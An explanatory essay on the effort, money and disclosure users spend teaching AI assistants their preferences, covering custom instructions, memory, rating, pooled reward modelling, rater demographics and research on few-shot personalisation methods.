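# Who bears the cost of teaching AI systems individual preferences

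## What does it mean to teach an AI system your preferences?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write a reply by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. A company trains one model for everybody, so two people who ask the same question get answers in much the same manner. Personalisation means using information about a user to adapt the responses to that user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes this in terms of probability. An ordinary model computes the probability of the next word given the words so far, and a personalised model also takes into account who the user is.

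An AI system needs information about a person to follow their preferences. The user can supply it deliberately, by stating a preference, choosing a setting or rating an answer (active personalisation), or the company's software can infer it from chats and other data (passive personalisation). The teaching cost is the time, effort and money a user spends, and the information they disclose, to make the system follow their preferences and to correct its mistakes.

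Elena, an invented user who lives in Seville, wants answers that are in Spanish, short, plainly worded and free of lists. She will mostly get Spanish just by writing in it, but she has to ask for the rest.

### Teaching by adding text

Elena can type "short, plain words, no lists" in every conversation. Her request becomes part of the text from which the model computes its reply, but the model itself doesn't change. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that the developer's software attaches the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new prompt, so she doesn't need to repeat the request within a conversation. A new conversation starts without those messages. At ten words a conversation and five conversations a day, she types about 18,000 words a year to keep getting the same kind of reply.

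Custom instructions let Elena write the sentence once, and the software then adds it to the start of every conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, on the web she opens Settings, selects Personalization, checks that customization is on and types the sentence. Free accounts and the low-priced Go plan allow 1,500 characters, and the other paid plans allow 5,000. Elena's request takes fewer than 100, so she doesn't need a more expensive plan, but someone who has to describe a disability, a job and a way of speaking might. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a menu of ready-made controls for things like brevity, formatting and emoji. With the menu, she doesn't have to word the instruction herself, but it covers only preferences that OpenAI anticipated, and plain Spanish is not among the examples.

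Memory is a product feature that stores facts from past chats and adds them to later ones. ChatGPT's version can draw on old chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The software selects what seems relevant and does not keep everything, so OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends an explicit saved memory for anything a user always wants applied.

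Few people seem to ask an AI system to remember something. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request, and 25 of the 80 users had ever made one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

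These figures probably understate how much users teach on purpose. Dash and colleagues searched the messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save". If Elena writes "no lists, please" and the software stores the preference, the entry counts as system-initiated, even though she supplied the words. The paper's example phrases are also in English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even with a generous correction, the software, not the user, usually determines when a memory gets written.

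An imported profile also ends up as text in a memory store. Suppose Elena has used ChatGPT for a year and wants to try Claude. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells users, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work," and promises a transfer in under a minute. She copies a prepared prompt into ChatGPT, then pastes the reply into Claude's settings, where software splits it into separate memory entries. The feature is free, but the prompt recommended in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* is a long paragraph of English, and Anthropic warns there that imports are experimental and may lose personal details unrelated to work. Gemini has a similar tool, but Elena cannot use it because Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as well as anyone under 18 and anyone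 on a work or school account.

### Teaching by rating

Elena might also press the thumbs-down button under a bulleted answer, expecting fewer bullets next time, but ratings mostly aren't used to adjust answers for individual users. In its account of what went wrong with an April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI wrote that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra signal in training the model, meaning the model that everyone gets. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before using it, so the rating can't change later answers for Elena specifically. She still gives up some privacy by rating an answer. Anthropic stores the entire conversation around a rating for up to five years, and a rating in ChatGPT shares the entire conversation with OpenAI even if the user has opted out of training.

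What happens to such judgements explains where the untaught behaviour of an assistant comes from. Developers collect preference comparisons, in each of which one person judges one of two responses to be better. They pay or ask people, called raters or annotators, to make them. From the comparisons they train a reward model, a second program that gives any response a score for how much people will like it. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

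P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly.

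The formula has one r and no term for who is choosing. This is pooled training, in which many people's preferences are combined without a record of whose is whose. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The two signals cancel, so the reward model gives both answers about the same score and serves neither user.

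An uneven split is worse for the minority. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a bulleted answer and 30 prefer prose. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in favour of bullets. This gap accurately describes the raters as a group, but in a pooled model the judgements of the 30 look like noise around a common taste. An assistant that gets more reward for bullets will lean towards bullets with everybody, including the 30.

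Some research methods need training data that records who made each comparison. For example, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each person's score is a weighted sum of a few base scores that all users share. One base score might reflect brevity and another formality, although the method learns them from data and nobody labels them beforehand. Once the base scores are learned, the method needs only a short list of weights for each new user.

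To find Elena's weights, the software would show her pairs of answers and ask which she prefers, choosing each pair so that her reply narrows down the weights as much as possible. Ten to twenty replies are enough, whereas a separate reward model for her would typically need thousands. The weights then steer the model's output as it writes, with no retraining. In a test with real users, answers tailored this way beat the default answers of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, 67% of the time. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same structure of shared directions and personal weights.

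This appeals to Elena because she only has to recognise what she wants, without describing it. But she can't read and edit a row of numbers as she can a sentence in her settings. Sampson and Bogen argue that with numerical user profiles in general, it is hard to work out which of a person's characteristics the numbers capture, let alone give that person control over them. The weights can also only combine directions that were present in earlier people's comparisons.

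### Two senses of "default"

If Elena does none of this, she gets the default, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean the model's untaught behaviour, which is the length, tone and layout that training has produced for a user the system knows nothing about. It can also mean a product's preset options, such as whether memory starts switched on. OpenAI, for instance, may train on the chats of personal accounts unless the user opts out, and it ships the newest version of memory switched off in its healthcare product and in regulated company workspaces.

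Where memory is on by default, a system may hold a long profile of a person who has never opened the settings, so keeping the presets does not mean the system is untaught. A company can change a preset in a day, but changing how a model behaves when it has no information about a user usually takes new training, or at least new standing instructions.

### The kinds of cost

Research on public administration has terms for costs like Elena's. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) describes administrative burdens as experiencing dealings with the state as onerous. These burdens consist of learning costs (finding out that a service exists and what it requires), compliance costs (time and effort spent on paperwork and documentation) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of the encounter). Most costs of teaching an AI system preferences correspond to one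 of these.

| Teaching cost | In Elena's case | Nearest administrative burden |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out that an option exists | Discovering custom instructions, and that the thumbs-down button will not do the job | Learning |
| Putting a preference into words | Turning annoyance at long bulleted answers into an instruction | No close match |
| Time | Typing, comparing pairs of answers, copying a profile across | Compliance |
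| Fees | None, unless her instructions outgrow the free limit | Compliance, as with application fees |
| Disclosure | A stored conversation for each rating, a growing profile in memory | Compliance, and psychological where it feels intrusive |
| Checking and correcting | Looking for a wrong fact in every place that may hold it | Compliance, and psychological where the error keeps returning |

Checking deserves attention because information can remain after a user tries to remove it. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place, and choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source.

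Research on administrative burden suggests that even burdens this small may be worth studying. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) cites surveys in which 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large US benefit for low-paid workers, did not know that it existed. It also draws on findings from behavioural economics that people overvalue their current situation and avoid a nuisance today even when the later gain is much larger. The same may apply to custom instructions. If writing them takes Elena two minutes and saves her five seconds a conversation, she recovers the time after 24 conversations, but she may well never write them.

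The comparison with claiming benefits has limits. A claimant has to document facts that already exist, such as income or an address, while Elena may not know what she wants until she has seen several answers she dislikes. If she gives up, she still gets an answer, whereas a claimant who gives up can end with nothing. Moynihan and colleagues also stress that many burdens serve a legitimate purpose, since a programme for the poor must somehow establish who is poor. Teaching an AI system doesn't screen anyone, but some of the work is unavoidable because only the user has the information.

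The argument that applies best to AI is that how a burden is split between institution and individual is often a choice. A welfare office can look up a claimant's income or demand payslips. An AI company can ask Elena ten questions, guess her preferences from her chats, wait for her to find the settings page, or spend its own money on a better starting point. Herd and Moynihan add that people with the fewest resources tend to struggle more with burdens, which reinforces inequality.

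### The worry about raters and users

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, applied this concern to language models before ChatGPT had a memory. They described a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a small group of raters, typically fewer than 100, sets the norm for everyone under guidelines that a few developers write. They called the result implicit personalisation. The phrase is useful because it implies that the default is already fitted to other people. If a user happens to share the raters' tastes, the company has already paid for the teaching she would otherwise have to do. Elena, who doesn't share them, has to undo that fitting through her own effort. The 2024 article compares the default to a suit off the rack, which fits a person of average build well.

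Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalisation could give users more control and better serve people whom the default serves badly, among them speakers of dialects, non-native speakers and people with disabilities. But the same articles list effort as a risk to the individual, describing it as a kind of volunteer labour from which the technology provider profits, and unequal access as a risk to society. They also connect the two risks, noting that minority communities may need to adapt the default more than others do and would then bear more of the effort.

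These benefits and risks come from earlier writing on language models, recommender systems and social media, and are not ranked by likelihood or severity. They are therefore hypotheses, and benefits and risks can occur together. Personalisation could give Elena answers much closer to what she wants and also widen the gap between her and a neighbour who has never heard of custom instructions.

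## Whose preferences are in the default?

If developers have already fitted the default to other people, as Kirk and colleagues argue, it matters who those people are. They influence the default at three points. A model first learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Raters then compare answers, and their choices make some ways of answering more likely and others less likely. The developer also writes rules for what the raters should reward. In a newer method, a second model, instead of people, compares the answers using those rules.

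### The raters

One of the few detailed descriptions of raters concerns InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the model's responses, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey, so each person represents about 5% of the results. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest had seven other nationalities. About three-quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Almost nine in ten had a university degree. An automatic check classified about 96% of the data as English, and the true share may have been above 99%.

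The people who compared responses for Anthropic's 2022 dataset, by contrast, all lived in the United States. Of these, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. These figures come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which reviewed what developers had published on six families of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Kirk and colleagues add that roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. The raters in OpenAI's earlier summarisation work were also more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

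It is therefore too simple to say that Western raters set the default. What the InstructGPT and Anthropic raters had in common was relative youth, education and work in English. (Chalkidis places 53% of the InstructGPT raters in Southeast Asia, but in the original table this is the share who gave Southeast Asian as their ethnicity.)

The raters applied OpenAI's idea of a good answer as well as their own. OpenAI screened candidate raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers' rankings, with a rough cut-off of 75%. Its instructions for the final evaluations asked for clear language and warned against "overly long or rambling answers", which Elena would have welcomed.

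Almost nothing is public about the raters for later models. Chalkidis found no rater demographics for any post-2022 model in the audit. Meta disclosed that people made about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people took part or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but did not specify whether these include preference comparisons. Anthropic describes its data workers' tasks, but not their backgrounds.

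Raters may also matter less than they once did. Meta reported that models generated most of the data for Llama 3's later training. If one model judges another's answers, it passes on preferences from its own training, and those preferences are even harder to trace to particular people.

### The written rules

All five developers in the audit describe their aims in roughly the same words: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The framework comes from a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers. For three of the six model families, the documents do not identify who chose these aims. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that the preferences were partly their own and, through them, OpenAI's.

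Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles a model uses to judge responses, borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and includes instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights that probably came from outside the company. Chalkidis connects it to a study, carried out in collaboration with Anthropic, whose participants wanted AI systems to adapt to people with disabilities. This is a rare case in which public input seems to have changed a specific rule.

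Principles this broad don't determine whether Elena gets a bulleted list. Two companies could both aim for helpfulness while one rewards thoroughness and the other brevity. In its 2022 work, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Alibaba's criteria for Qwen 2.5 were more specific and included conciseness as a goal. Where the rules are vague, the details depend on the habits of the raters or the judging model.

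### Whose opinions the answers match

Most research on whose views a model reflects uses opinion surveys, because pollsters have already asked thousands of people the same questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls to compare the distribution of answers from each of nine models with that of each of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly, and 0 means they are as far apart as the answer scale allows.

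The study helps separate the effect of text from that of human feedback. OpenAI's davinci model, trained only on text, scored 0.772 for similarity to the opinions of very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. text-davinci-003, also trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. The later model matched liberals better than conservatives, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did. One reason is that it put almost all its probability on a single answer, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while people within real groups disagree. Models trained with feedback also moved towards the views of educated and wealthy people.

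Raters can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons matched poorly with all nine models, including those never trained on human feedback. The absence of anyone over 64 in the InstructGPT survey therefore can't fully account for the result for older people.

These models are long obsolete. The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). The researchers put dozens of questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and used its most common answer. A person's score on a question is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between their answer and the model's to the number of options.

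The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The gap in similarity between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.0385. Muslim respondents scored 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any demographic group. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.0896. Differences in age, income and other demographics between the countries did not explain it.

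These gaps are consistent but small. On a question with five possible answers, 0.0385 is about a fifth of one step, and the distance between Sweden and Bulgaria is a little under half a step. The ten models' average scores differed more, ranging from 0.581 to 0.745. Even this range is hard to interpret as a difference in whom the models represent, because Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

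Other studies point in different directions:

- Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, where the influence of preference comparisons should be most direct. They matched people from the American South with less formal education best, the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for assistants. The method may contribute to this result. It converts reward scores into a spread of answers, and a reward model that scores every answer about equally will look most like a group whose members disagree.
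- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into five types. Current models come closest to a type marked by a strong orientation towards power and self-direction, which covers only 10.5% of respondents. The most common type covers 37.1%.
- *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily from one model and topic to the next.

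Wightman and colleagues found similar patterns across their ten models, except for age. The tilt towards better-off and better-educated people is therefore reasonably well supported for current models and European opinions. But the studies as a whole don't support a single profile of the person whose preferences the default reflects.

### Do groups want different responses?

A person's opinions about immigration or religion are weak evidence of how they want an assistant to explain a tax form. Elena and a neighbour who votes differently may both want short answers in plain Spanish. Unrepresentative raters lead to a bad default only if the groups missing from the panel want different responses than the groups on it do.

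There is little direct evidence, partly because public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about the raters, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people made about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was preferable in a described situation, with ten people judging each situation. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. However, the study asked only about conduct, not about length, tone or layout.

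A much larger survey, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found wide disagreement, but mostly between individuals. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four possible responses. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one response might appeal to faith and another might offer secular comfort.

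In every country, some people consistently preferred traditional responses and others secular ones, while the largest number were near the middle. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular side and favoured self-expression over security. These answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

The 41% figure does not mean that the default fails the other 59%, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant picked the default Llama response. The researchers also wrote the test to bring out differences in values, and many requests to an assistant don't involve any.

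Some apparent disagreement doesn't reflect preferences, because raters who are tired, confused or without an opinion still have to choose an answer. Their choices can look like a minority preference. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

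Skewed raters are therefore weaker evidence of a bad default than they first appear, at least for broad demographic groups. Even for opinions, where groups do differ, country and 15 personal characteristics together explained at most 43% of the variation between individuals in Wightman and colleagues' study. A panel with the right proportions of ages and nationalities would still contain people who want very different answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a pooled default can be good, because it found that training on a diverse group's combined preferences came close to training on each person's own.

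A default that suits most people on each trait can still fit many people poorly overall. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that mismatches add up when a user is in the minority on several traits at once. Suppose 60% of users are in the majority on length, 60% on formality and 60% on technical detail, and the three are unrelated. A default that follows the majority on each trait suits only about 22% of users on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The other 78% have at least one trait to correct.

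### Raters can only choose from what they see

Recruiting different raters does little good if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues had models produce four responses to each prompt in the usual way, by drawing each one independently. At least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and values of economic and physical security 30% of the time. The rest of the time, a rater who wanted such an answer could not choose it. The same presumably holds for layout, which the study did not test. If all four answers are long and bulleted, even raters who all want short prose, as Elena does, cannot show that preference by choosing among them.

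Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned models towards each set of values, using either the ordinary responses or the more varied ones. Models trained on the ordinary responses did barely better than the originals at expressing the target values, while those trained on the varied responses won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the models could learn the values, but not that people liked the outcome.

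The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset released by Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Anthropic's 2022 dataset had 115 raters and only English comparisons. For 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a developer can see how much they disagree. The dataset was built to add French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but not Spanish. A dataset like this can change a model's default only after a developer trains on it.

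### How pooling loses strength of preference

Even with ideal raters and varied responses, a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 100 users compare two explanations of a medical test result, answer A in specialist terms and answer B in plain words. Sixty find A slightly better, while the other forty can't follow it at all.

| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
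|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40 | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Average or total | 0.60 | 0.94 | A wins 60 to 40 |

If everyone reports only which answer is better, A wins 60 to 40, although B is worth far more on average. With a switch to B, the sixty people who prefer A would each lose 0.1, and the forty who prefer B would each gain a full point. If the sixty instead valued A at 1.0 and B at 0, and the forty valued A at 0.9 and B at 1.0, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but A would have the higher average, 0.96 against 0.40. Average value is only one possible standard for a default, but a developer who wanted to apply it could not tell from these votes which answer to choose.

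Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this more generally in *Distributional Preference Learning*. No method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses by average value, even with unlimited data. They also showed that the standard method, which trains a reward model on pooled comparisons, instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

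Under Borda count, the winner can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the list also includes answer C, a clumsier version of B that everyone values at 0.5. A still gets 60% of users against B and the same 60% against C, so it averages 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The choice of responses to show raters, which Zhang and colleagues found to be narrow in practice, can therefore decide which answer becomes the default.

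Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling preferences still ranks responses by their average value if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response and are independent between responses. This might be roughly true of two similar summaries of a news article. It fails in the medical example, because people differ enormously about A and hardly at all about B. The researchers give another example, a college admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money. The researchers also warn that overcorrecting, by giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

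### What noisy choices reveal

The medical example assumes that people always pick the answer they value more, even when the difference is tiny. Real people are less consistent. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who cannot understand A will almost never choose it. How often people choose against their preference therefore gives some indication of how strong it is.

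Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each user a separate Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(β × (value of A − value of B))

β measures how sharply people choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always pick what they value more. If β is 5, each of the sixty users picks A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and each of the forty with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. A then gets only about 38% of the choices overall, and B wins. If β is 20, the sixty pick A 88% of the time, and A wins again with 53%. The winner switches from B to A at a β of about 16.

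This solution depends on why the ratings are noisy. The formula assumes that people are inconsistent because they care little. If a rater instead clicks at random because she is tired or has misunderstood the question, as Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest some do, a strong preference will look like a weak one.

Some loss remains even if the formula is right. Gölz and colleagues measure it with distortion, which is the best average value any model could achieve divided by the average value a training method delivers, for the population on which the method does worst. In the medical example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. When each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2. At β = 5, every method therefore delivers at most about 40% of the achievable average for some population.

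The standard method has a distortion of at least about β, twice the minimum, even if training may change the model freely. In practice, developers keep the assistant close to the original model, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, keeps the distortion at about β/2 with or without that restriction. It searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

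These are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate how much value real users lose. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited data. But it generously assumes that the raters are a random sample of the users. A company could recruit a perfectly representative panel, train on its comparisons in the standard way, and still end up with a default that serves its users poorly on average.

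## How much effort does teaching take, and what does it buy?

When the default doesn't suit a user, the effort needed to correct it depends on the method. Elena needs about ten seconds to type "short, plain words, no lists". Volunteers in a 2026 experiment typically needed 26 minutes to fill in a questionnaire about themselves. Other methods, which show a new user a few pairs of answers and ask which is better, fall in between. Researchers have measured these methods most closely, usually by counting the choices a user has to make.

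### Three answers or thirty

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied that count directly in *P-GenRM*. P-GenRM, a reward model from Alibaba, reads a user's earlier choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want from the current request, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores candidate answers against them. The researchers tested whether it could predict which of two answers a person had preferred, where guessing would be right half the time. The 131 people in the test had used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models.

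| Comparisons supplied by each user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

The third answer added eight points and the fourth added nothing. The researchers' explanation is that one choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. The standard errors are around two points, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

A pooled reward model, which used no information about the individual, got 67.2% right on the same test. Users who gave one or two answers would therefore have done better with the pooled model, and even three answers improved on it by only 5.5 points. The test also favoured personalisation, because its designers had selected users whose choices seemed especially personal. On a second dataset, the gain over the pooled model was two points.

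Reward factorisation, which gives each user a short list of weights on shared base scores, also works with few answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, it needed five answers from each user to beat a pooled reward model. The tailored responses won 77% of comparisons with untailored ones after five answers and 83% after ten. Doubling the number of answers to twenty raised the win rate only to 85%.

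Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same structure and report good results with about 30 answers. Their main tests used artificial raters that each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new rater, the method predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than chance. Few people have strong preferences about properties like the number of adverbs, so this result may be weak evidence of how well those models would infer an ordinary person's taste.

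A model can also learn to use such examples well. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it could infer a new user's taste from a few choices in its prompt. Its answers beat those of models that weren't personalized 87% of the time with synthetic users, but 70% of the time with real ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues' results also look weaker with people. They recruited 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs, the first 15 to teach the system and the other 15 to test it. The 67% win rate over GPT-4o has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

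The PRISM-X experiment gives some idea of how far to trust simulated users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play individual participants and rank the four conversations each participant had held. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. The simulated users did get the overall popularity of the four models almost exactly right. Simulations are therefore reasonable evidence about which method works better on average, but much poorer evidence about how many answers a particular person will have to give.

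### Where the rest of the information comes from

Three answers, or even thirty, contain very little information about how someone wants every future question answered, so these methods use other people's answers to supply what is missing.

Reward factorisation and reward features both learn the shared scores from other people's comparisons, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, using more than six shared scores brought little improvement, leaving about six weights to estimate for each new user.

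P-GenRM uses similar people's preferences more directly. It sorts earlier users into 50 groups, finds the group closest to the new user, and scores each answer partly as the most similar members would. When Zhang and colleagues combined 16 sets of criteria inferred from the user's own choices with those of eight similar users, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.9%. With 16 similar users instead of eight, it fell to 72.6%. With only the eight similar users' criteria, it was 66.9%, about the same as the pooled model. Other people's preferences seem to work best as a supplement to the user's own.

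Research on screen design most clearly separates what the pool of earlier participants contributes from what a new user does. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Their system represents a new user as a weighted mixture of those 20 people. The weights start equal, then shift towards the people who would have made the same choices as the new user.

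With no answers from the new user, the system predicted 61.1% of choices correctly, and with eight answers it predicted 62.1%. A general-purpose evaluator of screen designs, which had no access to the 20 people's judgements, predicted 56.5% correctly. Most of the improvement over that evaluator therefore required no answers from the new user.

The 20 people each spent two and a half to four hours on the comparisons at $15.55 an hour, or roughly $780 to $1,240 in total. The researchers paid this once, and every later user could benefit.

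Peng and colleagues also ran a live test, in which 12 new users judged freshly generated screens. Each user first answered eight questions and described their tastes in writing, typically in 28 words. Screens chosen by the mixture method won 60% of their comparisons. Screens that a language model chose from the same candidates, using only the written description, won 51%. This is encouraging, but none of the competing systems used the 20 people's judgements without the new user's eight answers, so the test can't show how much of the win was due to the new user's effort.

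If the pool does so much of the work, it matters how a developer spends the money to build it. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population of users. When there are many raters, the main term of the bound is

√(2g(W/n + B)/m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. W measures how much the model's error varies among one rater's comparisons, B measures how much the average error varies from rater to rater, and g depends only on how confident the developer wants to be. Adding raters reduces both the W and B parts, but adding comparisons from the same raters reduces only the W part.

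Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons and W equals B. The term is about seven times as large with 100 raters making 100 comparisons each as with 10,000 raters making one each. The developer would still want several answers per rater, because a single choice reveals little about that person's weights. But Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which about 20 workers supplied 80% of the comparisons, relied on far fewer raters than would be best under the bound.

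### Asking better questions

A new user's choices also reveal more if the software selects the comparisons well. Suppose Elena has twice picked the shorter of two answers. A third choice between a short answer and a long one will probably just confirm that she prefers short ones. If the software instead shows her two answers of equal length, one plainly worded and one formal, her choice will add information about the wording she prefers.

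Reward factorisation makes this precise by tracking the range of weights that fit the user's answers so far. The software then looks for the pair of responses whose comparison varies most across that range. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it took more than 40 random questions to teach the system as much as 15 chosen this way.

Peng and colleagues choose the questions likely to reveal the most about which earlier users the newcomer resembles. Suppose four earlier users match Elena equally well. Asking her about a pair on which all four made the same choice won't separate them, but if they split two and two, her answer favours one half over the other. With perfectly reliable answers, each question could halve the field, so eight questions could distinguish 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

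Real answers are less reliable than that, so the system adjusts the weights without ruling anyone out:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the earlier user would have given this answer

Suppose two earlier users each have a weight of 50%. One would choose the plain answer 80% of the time and the other 40%. After Elena chooses the plain answer, their weights become 67% and 33%. The reweighting helps her only if somebody in the pool has tastes like hers.

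### From answers to minutes

The 20 participants in Peng and colleagues' study took about 15 to 24 seconds per comparison, so the researchers estimate that eight comparisons take two to three minutes. At the same pace, 30 would take between seven and twelve minutes.

People can judge a phone screen at a glance, but they have to read text. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes. The three comparisons that P-GenRM needs would then take seven and a half minutes, and 30 comparisons would take an hour and a quarter. Slower readers would need longer. A developer can reduce this time by asking about short excerpts, but excerpts can't show whether a user likes long answers.

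*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, directly measured how long a questionnaire takes. Participants earned $20 an hour for completing an intake survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, before five days of conversations with an AI system about their relationships. The survey covered demographics, life events, lifestyle, hobbies and personal circumstances, and included several psychological scales. For one group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the responses into a written profile, which the system used in every conversation.

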